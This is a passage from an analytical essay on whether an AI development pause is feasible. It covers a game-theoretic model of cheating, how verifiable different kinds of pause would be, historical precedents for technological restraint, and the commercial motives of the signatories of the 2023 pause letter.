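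In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and the follower starts six months behind. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

Gan then asks when an agreement would still be worth keeping. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A country that gets caught in time falls back to 1. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, cheating doesn't pay when

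$$2.5 \geq q + 3.2(1-q)$$

which means *q* must be at least 32%. Inspectors who have less time must search more intensively to reach that figure, so the cost of monitoring rises during the pause. A country won't pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
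| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A joint commitment to safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable. Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original cost of monitoring.

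The dates come from invented payoffs, so they aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. With a 32% chance of detection, a cheater would usually go undetected, which would reassure few governments. In Gan's example, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends, even if the follower has overtaken the leader in the meantime. The shrinking time to react is therefore a serious problem only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

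Greater fear of AI doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain. In Gan's main example, an open race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance is 80% instead, the leader would rather let a cheater advance than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible, at least until safety research has made racing less dangerous.

The basic mechanism is still plausible. If countries limited the growth of their chip stocks as well as the use of the chips, the time to react would shrink more slowly. For a pause meant to last many years, limiting new chips may be as important as limiting training.

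### Would enforcement need mass surveillance?

Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, opposed Hendrycks's proposal at the DealBook Summit. According to Constantin, he said that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

The difficulty of checking compliance seems exaggerated for a pause that covers only the biggest training runs. Those need thousands of expensive chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have to watch only a few companies and their suppliers.

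The objection is much stronger against a long ban on research. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, sting operations and workplaces that ban personal phones. It also includes automatic scanning of people's conversations with AI models, to catch anyone using the models for forbidden research. To work well, the scanning would have to cover nearly all the chips capable of running such models. Many AI companies already scan conversations for misuse, but a government system that scanned nearly all conversations would seriously threaten privacy.

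Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Safeguards would help, such as having the scanning report only likely violations and having a judge approve searches. But in a country without independent courts, people would have little protection against a government that ignored the safeguards.

Surveillance would also have to grow as training became cheaper. A pause of a year or two could probably rely on inspecting large data centres, but one lasting decades might need something closer to what Hodak fears. People who want a long pause should therefore say how much monitoring they would accept.

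### Which pause is easier to check?

| What stops | What inspectors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | Whether customers can use them | Private access for a few customers, or a new model sold as a small update |
| Large training runs | Chips and data centres | Secret facilities, and training that resembles ordinary use |
| Capabilities research above a compute cap | Records of what a company's chips do | Distinguishing capabilities research from safety research |
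| Use of new models in research during a waiting period | Internal records and the work of AI agents | Evaluators need access to almost everything |
| All capabilities research | Researchers, code and small groups of chips | Small experiments leave little evidence |

A release pause is by far the easiest to check, because a company can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. Competitors would have strong reason to report violations, and anyone could see if a company published a model's weights. Governments could enforce most of the pause without inspecting data centres.

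But a release pause would do little to ease the rivalry between countries. The United States and China each mainly fear what the other could do with a more powerful model in its army, intelligence services or research laboratories, and none of those uses requires a public release. Each would still have to guess what the other was building, and would have fewer public models to judge from.

A halt to large training runs addresses more of that fear and is still reasonably easy to check if both countries let inspectors in. It is probably the most a first agreement could verify with existing methods, though small experiments and much of the later training would be checked less reliably.

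## Is it true that technology cannot be stopped?

Rivalry is one reason to call a pause hopeless. Another is history. People have always built whatever they could build, the argument goes, so they will build more capable AI too. This could mean any of three things:

1. Nobody has ever stopped a technology.
2. People have stopped some technologies for a while, but never for good.
3. Nobody has stopped a technology as useful as AI and as easy to copy.

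The claim that nobody has ever stopped a technology is false, because there are many counterexamples. Nobody can really test the claim that no technology has been stopped for good, because a ban that has held for fifty years might still end next year. That claim also matters little for most proposed AI pauses, which would end after some period or once researchers had shown that the work was safe. The serious version of the argument compares AI with other useful and easily copied technologies.

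### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the argument that technology cannot be stopped. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he suggested that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities (things technology allows people to do) that any possible technology could provide. He called this the *technological completion conjecture*.

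His reason is that neglecting one line of research doesn't stop progress elsewhere. Instruments and general understanding keep improving until someone reaches the capability by another route, or until the neglected route takes very little effort. For example, suppose governments banned large training runs for thirty years. Engineers would still make better chips for games and weather forecasts, and mathematicians would still find better algorithms. Eventually a university might be able to train, with one room of computers, a model that now requires a data centre.

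The conjecture is a good argument against relying on a ban to last forever, but a much weaker one against a pause, because it includes no timeline. Bostrom accepts that people can get some capabilities sooner by funding one kind of research rather than another, so they can presumably get others later. He also notes that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. Someone could accept the conjecture and still want ten more years of safety research before the dangerous capability arrives.

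Bostrom does not treat the conjecture as certain either. It would be false if some capability remained too difficult to achieve no matter how long people tried, or if people could develop a technology but never did.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people tend to treat any force that isn't zero as if it were infinitely strong. They count a halt as worthless if it can't be permanent, and a rule as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She would rather ask how much delay a measure would cause.

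Believing that technology cannot be stopped can also help make it true. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. A company that expects its rivals to build something anyway has less reason to hold back.

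### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

In his 2023 conversation with Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun compared the proposed AI pause to the Ottoman Empire's treatment of the printing press. He said the Ottomans had stopped printing because they feared it would lead people to think outside religious orthodoxy, and that a region once dominant in mathematics and science had become an intellectual backwater.

LeCun was arguing that stopping a technology is harmful, not that it is impossible. If his account were right, it would be a strong counterexample to the inevitability argument, because a government would have kept out the printing press for more than two centuries even though it was extremely useful and fairly easy to copy.

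The evidence for an outright Ottoman ban on printing is poor, though many historians still repeat the story. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces it to a rumour in early modern Europe, which nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted and twentieth-century historians put into its settled form. André Thevet, a French priest, was probably the first to publish it, according to Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*. Thevet wrote in 1584 that Sultan Bayezid II had forbidden printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that the next sultan had confirmed the order in 1515. He gave no source, and nobody has found either order in the Ottoman archives.

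Other evidence is hard to reconcile with a ban. In 1483, the year of the supposed order, a Florentine merchant delivered a printed geography book to Bayezid as a gift. Ten years later, Sephardic Jews set up a press in Istanbul. In 1588, a later sultan told his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

Still, Muslims in Istanbul didn't open a press of their own for books in Arabic script until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Leber thinks demand was too low to sustain one. The sales figures in *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev 2025) support this. In the 1590s a press in Rome printed three scholarly works in Arabic, including Avicenna's medical textbook, to sell in the Ottoman Empire. More than 3,900 copies were still unsold in Florence in the eighteenth century.

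But the Ottomans did restrict printing. Sabev cites sixteenth- and seventeenth-century travellers who reported that Jewish printers in Istanbul were not allowed to use Arabic type. Officials confiscated some imported religious books, and in the nineteenth century they burned some of them. The 1727 permission to print excluded Islamic religious works, and the first officially approved Ottoman printing of the Qur'an did not appear until 1874.

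Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012) argue in *The political economy of mass printing* that the Ottoman sultans regulated printing heavily because it would have weakened the religious authorities, who gave the sultans' rule legitimacy. The sultans allowed printing in Arabic script after they had found other sources of legitimacy.

Whichever explanation is right, the government did not suppress something that everybody wanted. Jewish, Armenian and Greek communities wanted presses and had them early. For Muslim readers, weak demand and the objections of powerful groups seem to have been enough to delay a very useful technology for generations. Demand for AI is already strong, so AI is more like the Hebrew presses.

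### Eight cases of restraint

The table covers eight better-known cases. It separates research from building and use, because a government can ban a product while letting scientists study the technology behind it.

| Case | What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | Why it ended or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Research: certain experiments | The biologists themselves | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed |
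| Gain-of-function research | Research: new US federal funding | The White House | October 2014 to December 2017 | Officials replaced the pause with case-by-case review |
| Nuclear tests | Research: all tests at first, later those above ground, then nearly all | The nuclear powers | 1958 to 1961; from 1963; from the 1990s | The Soviet Union broke the first halt; later ones held better |
| Human cloning | Use: the birth of a cloned person | Many governments | Since the late 1990s | Strong moral objections, high risks and little demand |
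| Inherited gene editing | Use: pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientists, then governments | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 | Strong norms and criminal penalties |
| Biological weapons | Building: development, production and stockpiling | The members of a treaty | Since 1975 | Most states saw little military value; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Supersonic airliners | Building and use: an American airliner, then flights over US land | Congress and the aviation regulator | Since the early 1970s | Noise, and costs that few passengers would pay |
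| Guns in Japan | Building: production without permission | The Tokugawa shoguns | About 250 years | A long peace, which foreign pressure ended |

### When scientists stopped their own research

Supporters of an AI pause cite the recombinant DNA moratorium more often than any other example. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They worried that a harmless gut bacterium might become resistant to antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer.

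In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as those with animal tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

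About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. These matched the precautions to the experiment, on a scale from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers). For some work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

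Congress never passed a law on the subject. But NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

The danger turned out to be small. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) mentions hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. So the halt may have been unnecessary. But it slowed the field only briefly, and Berg believes it won scientists the public's trust and helped them avoid harsher laws.

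Berg doubts that the same method would work on later controversies. In 1974 the researchers raised the alarm before anyone else and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form. He thinks a similar conference would fail where the participants have strong financial interests or irreconcilable moral views. Some money was involved even then. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. But the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and no company had billions of dollars at stake in the next year's experiments.

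Some virology research has also been paused, though with a less clear-cut outcome. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could help bird flu spread between mammals, but it lasted about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and later exempted some projects.

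The pause ended in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing individual proposals. The pause had never applied to work that other countries or private donors paid for. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research, so the review procedure had not settled the argument.

In both fields, most researchers depended on the same few public funders. Frontier AI companies get their money from customers and private investors, so governments would have to restrain them through laws and export controls rather than through grants.

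### Cloning and gene editing

When Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected human clones to follow. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. A few publicity seekers have since claimed that a cloned human was born, but nobody has produced credible evidence. Scientists have still made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported the birth of cloned monkeys, which suggests that the remaining technical barriers to cloning humans could be overcome.

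Heritable gene editing is a harder test of whether technology can be stopped, because it is cheaper and more people might want it. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the procedure. They did not ask for an end to laboratory research.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later amended its criminal law to specifically ban implanting edited embryos.

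People who believe that technology can't be stopped will say that He Jiankui proved it was only a matter of time before someone made gene-edited babies. Defenders of restraint will say that one man did it, went to prison, and had few, if any, imitators. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters for AI depends on how much harm one breach can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk. If a single secret project could build an AI that people can't control, even one breach in a decade would be too many.

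Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic enhancement, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. But the benefits would take about twenty years to arrive, because the children would have to grow up, while a government can benefit from a better AI model the same week it starts using it. The size of the advantage from genetic enhancement is also very uncertain.

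### Weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest example of the danger of agreements that nobody can check. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors and allows research for protective purposes.

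The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when insiders defected around the end of the Cold War, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

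The treaty did not stop the country that most wanted to cheat. It probably did more to discourage others, because a state that openly built such weapons would have faced outrage and sanctions. AI would be harder to restrict because generals have few doubts about its usefulness, whereas they did doubt the usefulness of germs, which can blow back onto their own troops.

Efforts to stop nuclear testing have gone better, after a bad start. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, with dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. The Soviets had evidently used part of the halt to prepare.

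The 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, was more modest and has lasted. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The other nuclear powers moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons. A comprehensive ban has been open for signature since 1996 but has never come into force. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

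The limits on nuclear testing are unusual because governments accepted this restraint on research during an arms race, despite an obvious military interest. It helped that sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, which makes cheating difficult. The established nuclear powers also no longer had much need for tests by the 1990s, because they had enough data from more than 2,000 explosions to maintain their weapons with computer simulations and smaller experiments.

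### Airliners and muskets

Weak demand partly explains some of the best-known cases of technological restraint. In 1971 Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and it flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service.

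The noise rules hurt Concorde by ruling out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But Concorde also burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 people, and most travellers preferred a cheaper seat. Private companies are now working on supersonic airliners again, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. If quieter and cheaper designs succeed, such flights will have been delayed by about fifty years rather than stopped.

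Japan's supposed abandonment of guns has the same weakness. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a huge scale. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin wrote that the Tokugawa shoguns then restricted gunmaking and the country returned to the sword for more than two centuries. He meant this as a lesson for the nuclear age. It would be a remarkable one, because guns were useful and thousands of Japanese craftsmen already knew how to make them.

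Later historians have objected that Japan never gave up guns. The shoguns and regional lords kept arsenals, and David Howell has shown that farmers owned large numbers of guns, mainly to protect crops from wild animals. The shoguns did control who could make and own guns. Military gun design also stagnated, but Japan had almost no wars after the 1630s and so had little need for better guns. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japanese leaders rearmed quickly.

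The shoguns still controlled a dangerous technology for a long time. But they faced no immediate threat from a foreign rival, and they acted after they had won the civil wars.

### Did people restrain use more often than research?

Of these eight cases, three are restraints on research and five are restraints on building or use. The cases are not a random sample, so the count means little, and how the restraints ended is more informative.

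The two halts to biological research were short, and each ended when scientists or officials agreed on rules for continuing. The restraints on cloning and gene editing have lasted longer, and they allowed laboratory work to continue. This makes sense because a ban on use restricts scientists less and has a clearer line to enforce, since it is easier to establish that a birth has happened than to determine which of many possible purposes an experiment serves.

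On this evidence, a release pause has better precedents than a development pause. The main exception is the nuclear test bans, which covered research that is impossible to hide. Among AI activities, huge training runs are the hardest to hide and small experiments are the easiest.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. AI Impacts found this when it studied nuclear power, human challenge trials (which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and geoengineering (the use of technology to cool the planet). Its 2023 summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, explains how this happened with nuclear power. At first, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition directly raised the cost of plants. They also led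 companies to build fewer plants and so learn less about how to build them cheaply and safely.

A release pause probably wouldn't have this effect on AI. A nuclear company can't learn much from a reactor it isn't allowed to build, but an AI company could still learn from using an unreleased model in its own research.

Restraints on research can also collapse quickly if they depend on a taboo. For years climate scientists avoided studying geoengineering. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

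### Forgotten cases and false ones

Any list of restrained technologies is skewed, because people remember technologies that were built better than those that weren't. Few people know, for example, that Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, also had plans for a bomb, never built, that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

That example comes from the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, who has gathered about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay published on Verfassungsblog. They include radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. By his count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes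 and abandoned most of them.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint for two reasons. First, histories mention unbuilt technologies only briefly, if anyone recorded them at all. Second, when historians do find one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that every project on such lists was a good idea. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's examples, were expensive and dangerous, and the people who cancelled them may have given up very little. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to tell why a project ended, and that many of his cases need more study.

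AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition to try to exclude technologies that were just bad ideas. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harms to others. Supersonic airliners and the Japanese gun probably would not meet that definition.

The three studies AI Impacts has completed involve large sums. It estimates that geoengineering could provide benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, and that safety regulation has made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Its biggest doubt about these cases is whether any company or official was strongly tempted, since most of the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer would not have earned much more by proving its covid vaccine a month earlier, though this would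 have saved thousands of lives.

Grace's list partly shares this problem. Her most striking example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Officials held up a valuable technology out of caution, but most of the deaths occur in poor countries, where drug companies expect little profit.

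A third distortion, rarely discussed, is that an undiscovered secret programme looks the same as restraint. Until defectors revealed its programme, an outsider could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons.

These errors don't cancel out neatly, and nobody can say what share of dangerous technologies people have managed to restrain. But the errors affect the three claims differently. If nine in ten of Maas's cases turned out to be projects that would never have been profitable, the remaining 16 would still disprove the claim that nobody has ever stopped a technology. They would not show that anyone can stop a highly profitable technology with many willing buyers.

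### How AI compares

Several features recur in the cases where restraint worked, though no case has all of them. The table shows how far each one applies to frontier AI.

| What helped | Where it helped | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers raised the alarm themselves | Recombinant DNA, gene editing | Yes, though most AI researchers have not asked for a halt |
| The forbidden act was easy to detect | Nuclear tests, supersonic flights | For the largest training runs; not for small experiments |
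| A few bodies controlled the money or equipment | Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research | Partly: few companies make advanced chips, but many investors fund AI |
| People had an adequate substitute | Nuclear tests, supersonic airliners | Partly: existing models would stay on sale under most proposals |
| Holding back cost the decision-makers little | Cloning, biological weapons | No |
| People could tolerate a few breaches | Gene editing | For ordinary harms; perhaps not for loss of control |

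The row on cost is the most damaging to the case for a pause. Every technology in the earlier table that was restrained for a long time had either weak demand or a tolerable alternative. AI companies already earn a lot from their models and expect to earn far more from better ones. Maas, who is more hopeful about restraint than most people, similarly argues that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable products along the way, and a single institution in charge. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all.

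Grace replies that the most dangerous kind of AI, which would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, isn't valuable to them, so no economic force pushes them to build it. She compares it to a machine for spreading caviar on roads, which would also be foolish to want. The comparison holds only if the builders believe in the danger. She admits that they might not, or that they might gain a great deal before any disaster. AI developers are in roughly that position, since every model so far has been useful and none has been catastrophic.

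AI is also hard to define in law. AI Impacts notes that everyone can tell when a nuclear power station is being built, while a data centre that is training an AI may look much like one that is updating a search engine. Partial success may also be less useful with AI. Preventing half of all nuclear plants removes about half the danger, but if one AI system could endanger the whole world, regulation that was only as effective as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

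On the other hand, the claim that AI is easy to copy holds only for finished models whose weights are public, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Training a new frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a large staff of specialists. That makes it harder to reproduce than recombinant DNA work, which well-equipped biology departments were soon able to do, and closer to enriching uranium. A pause on the biggest training runs would therefore apply to the part of AI that is hardest to reproduce. That advantage would shrink as training became cheaper.

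With that correction, the claim about useful and easily copied technologies is still roughly true. In none of these cases did people halt, for decades, a technology that was profitable, in great demand and within reach of many competitors. This record would be stronger evidence that such technologies can't be stopped if people had often tried and failed, but there have been few serious attempts. Nobody organised an international effort to stop the steam engine or the transistor, and hardly anyone at the time thought that either might kill everyone.

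Whether a halt is feasible also depends on how long it must last. The bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests are the closest successful precedents for the decades-long prohibition that some people want, but both activities were much easier to give up than AI would be. A pause of several months to three years has direct precedents in the 1974 moratorium by biologists on some recombinant DNA experiments and the White House's 2014 pause in funding for some gain-of-function research. Scientists badly wanted to continue some of this research. Neither pause had to stop an industry at the height of an investment boom, so a government that tried to pause AI would need stronger measures than a letter in a scientific journal or control over research grants.

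## Do the people who call for a pause stand to gain from it?

Some critics of a pause object mainly to who is asking for it. In 2023 they said that late entrants to the AI market wanted the leaders to stop so that they could catch up. In 2026 the leaders asked for slower progress, and critics accused them of wanting rules that would keep newcomers out. Both charges can be true of different companies, because some kinds of pause help a company that is behind and others help the one in front.

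### Musk and the 2023 letter

Elon Musk is the main example of a late entrant calling for a pause. According to a Nevada business filing, he founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March 2023. The open letter he signed, dated 22 March, asked his new competitors to stop training stronger models. By the time the filing surfaced, he had reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*.

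Three months later Musk told a technology conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023).

The letter came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why Musk hadn't disclosed his new company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The Verge put the signing before the company's founding, but the Nevada filing shows that the company came first. Musk's answer was a poor one, because readers of a non-binding letter might still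 have wanted to know that one of its most famous supporters was about to enter the market.

Savitt, representing OpenAI, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had its own reasons to say so, since it was arguing that the lawsuit was meant to hold it back and help xAI, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. The judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, and the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't show why he signed the letter.

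Musk was publicly warning about AI in 2014, long before he started his company, and in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later published the letter. But he has also long wanted to build the technology himself. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Achiam understood that Musk wanted to build human-level AI very fast, because he feared what others would do if they got it first. When Achiam objected that racing was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so he isn't a neutral witness either.

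If Achiam's account is right, Musk may sincerely fear AI and also want to be the person who builds it. A pause that stopped his rivals would serve both motives, and nothing in the public record shows which motive mattered more to him.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. He found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was using it to slow the competition, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Even so, if Tegmark is right about the drafting, Musk's business plans could explain why he signed, but not why the drafters proposed a pause or set the limit at GPT-4.

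### Who gains from which pause?

Suppose company A leads the market, and company B would need six months at its present speed to build what A has today. Start-up C has chips and researchers but nothing on sale yet. The table shows what would happen under six rules if each lasted a year and everyone obeyed them.

| Rule | Company B, six months behind | Start-up C | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
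| Nobody may train a model stronger than A's current one | Draws level after six months and stays level | Can train up to the same limit | B and C |
| Nobody may train a stronger model than their own latest | Stays six months behind all year | Can't build a first model | A |
| Nobody may release a new model, but research continues | Sells its older model against A's better one all year | Has nothing to sell | A |
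| Nobody may use more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research | Stays roughly six months behind if its research shrinks as much as A's | Loses most of its research, because it has no customers to serve | A |
| Every new model needs an expensive approval | Can probably pay | May be unable to pay | A and B |
| The same, but only for companies with large revenues | Pays, as A does | Pays nothing until it grows | C |

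The late-entrant claim fits the first rule well, even if the limit is a little above A's current model. If it were two months of progress above, A would reach it after two months and B after eight, so B would still catch up before the year ended.

The 2023 letter proposed a limit of this kind, but a six-month pause would probably have done little to help competitors catch up with OpenAI. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, the pause would hardly have held OpenAI back, and competitors could have caught up just as much without it. A six-month pause could in theory close a six-month gap, but X.AI was further behind than that. It announced its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, after the pause would have ended, and by the company's own tests GPT-4 was still better. At the 2026 trial Musk called his company "technically a competitor"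 but much smaller than OpenAI, according to The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*. He might have gained more from a longer pause, which the letter allowed by asking for at least six months.

A release pause has the opposite effect. B could otherwise sell something as good as A's current model in six months, but the pause would leave customers choosing between A's current model and B's older one for the whole year. Both companies could continue their research, but A would have more sales to pay for it.

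The same percentage cap on capabilities research would be harder on a start-up than on a large company. A large company that now uses 64% of its computing power for this research would have to cut it a little more than fourfold to reach 15%. A start-up that uses 95% would have to cut it more than sixfold, and it has fewer chips. A cap set as a fixed number of chips would be harder on large companies, because small ones might already be below it.

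Approval rules favour rich companies if the cost per model is the same for everyone. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If the tests and paperwork cost $20 million, for example, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of a year's revenue at that rate, while a start-up that had raised $50 million would spend 40% of the money.

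### The other signatories

There is no reliable count of how many signatories of the 2023 letter had a commercial stake in AI, and any count would depend on whether it included employees, shareholders and professors who advise companies. Some clearly did. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which makes image generators. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had led an early investment in Anthropic, which was then well behind OpenAI. Several DeepMind researchers also signed while Google was hurrying to compete with ChatGPT.

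But other late entrants opposed the pause. Mollman reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the start-up Cohere, called it "not plausibly implementable". Yann LeCun argued against it while he worked for Meta, which also trailed OpenAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw a collective action problem and thought the letter was probably meant to start a conversation. If companies had mainly seen the pause as a chance to catch up, we would expect more of those behind OpenAI to have supported it.

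The best evidence about the signatories' reasons comes from two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec. They approached the first hundred people on the list, and 37 gave interviews or answered a questionnaire. Relatively few were worried about AI as a looming threat to humanity, according to a Wired report that MIT News summarised. Most agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many did not expect or advocate a pause.

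Musk's remark at the conference is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because academics who had no company to build also signed the letter without expecting anyone to stop. The remark is better evidence that signing the letter did not amount to endorsing its main demand.

The study is weak evidence about concealed motives. Struckman and Kupiec explain in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that they wrote it for a university course and that the participants read and approved the way it presented their views. Few people would approve a description of themselves as trying to slow down a competitor. Those who agreed to talk may also have differed from the 63 or so who did not.

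People can gain from a pause campaign without owning any part of an AI company. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Researchers who study catastrophic risks get more money and attention when the public worries about those risks, but the same is true of researchers who study bias or misinformation. It would be odd to dismiss everyone who studies a danger because they have a career in it.

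The most radical proposals also don't come mainly from people with a commercial interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, as thezvi reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. Dan Hendrycks, who now wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, has advised Musk's xAI on safety, but for a salary of one dollar.

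### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry or its biggest companies shape the rules to protect themselves rather than the public. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting it. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude, he wrote that such warnings were meant to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

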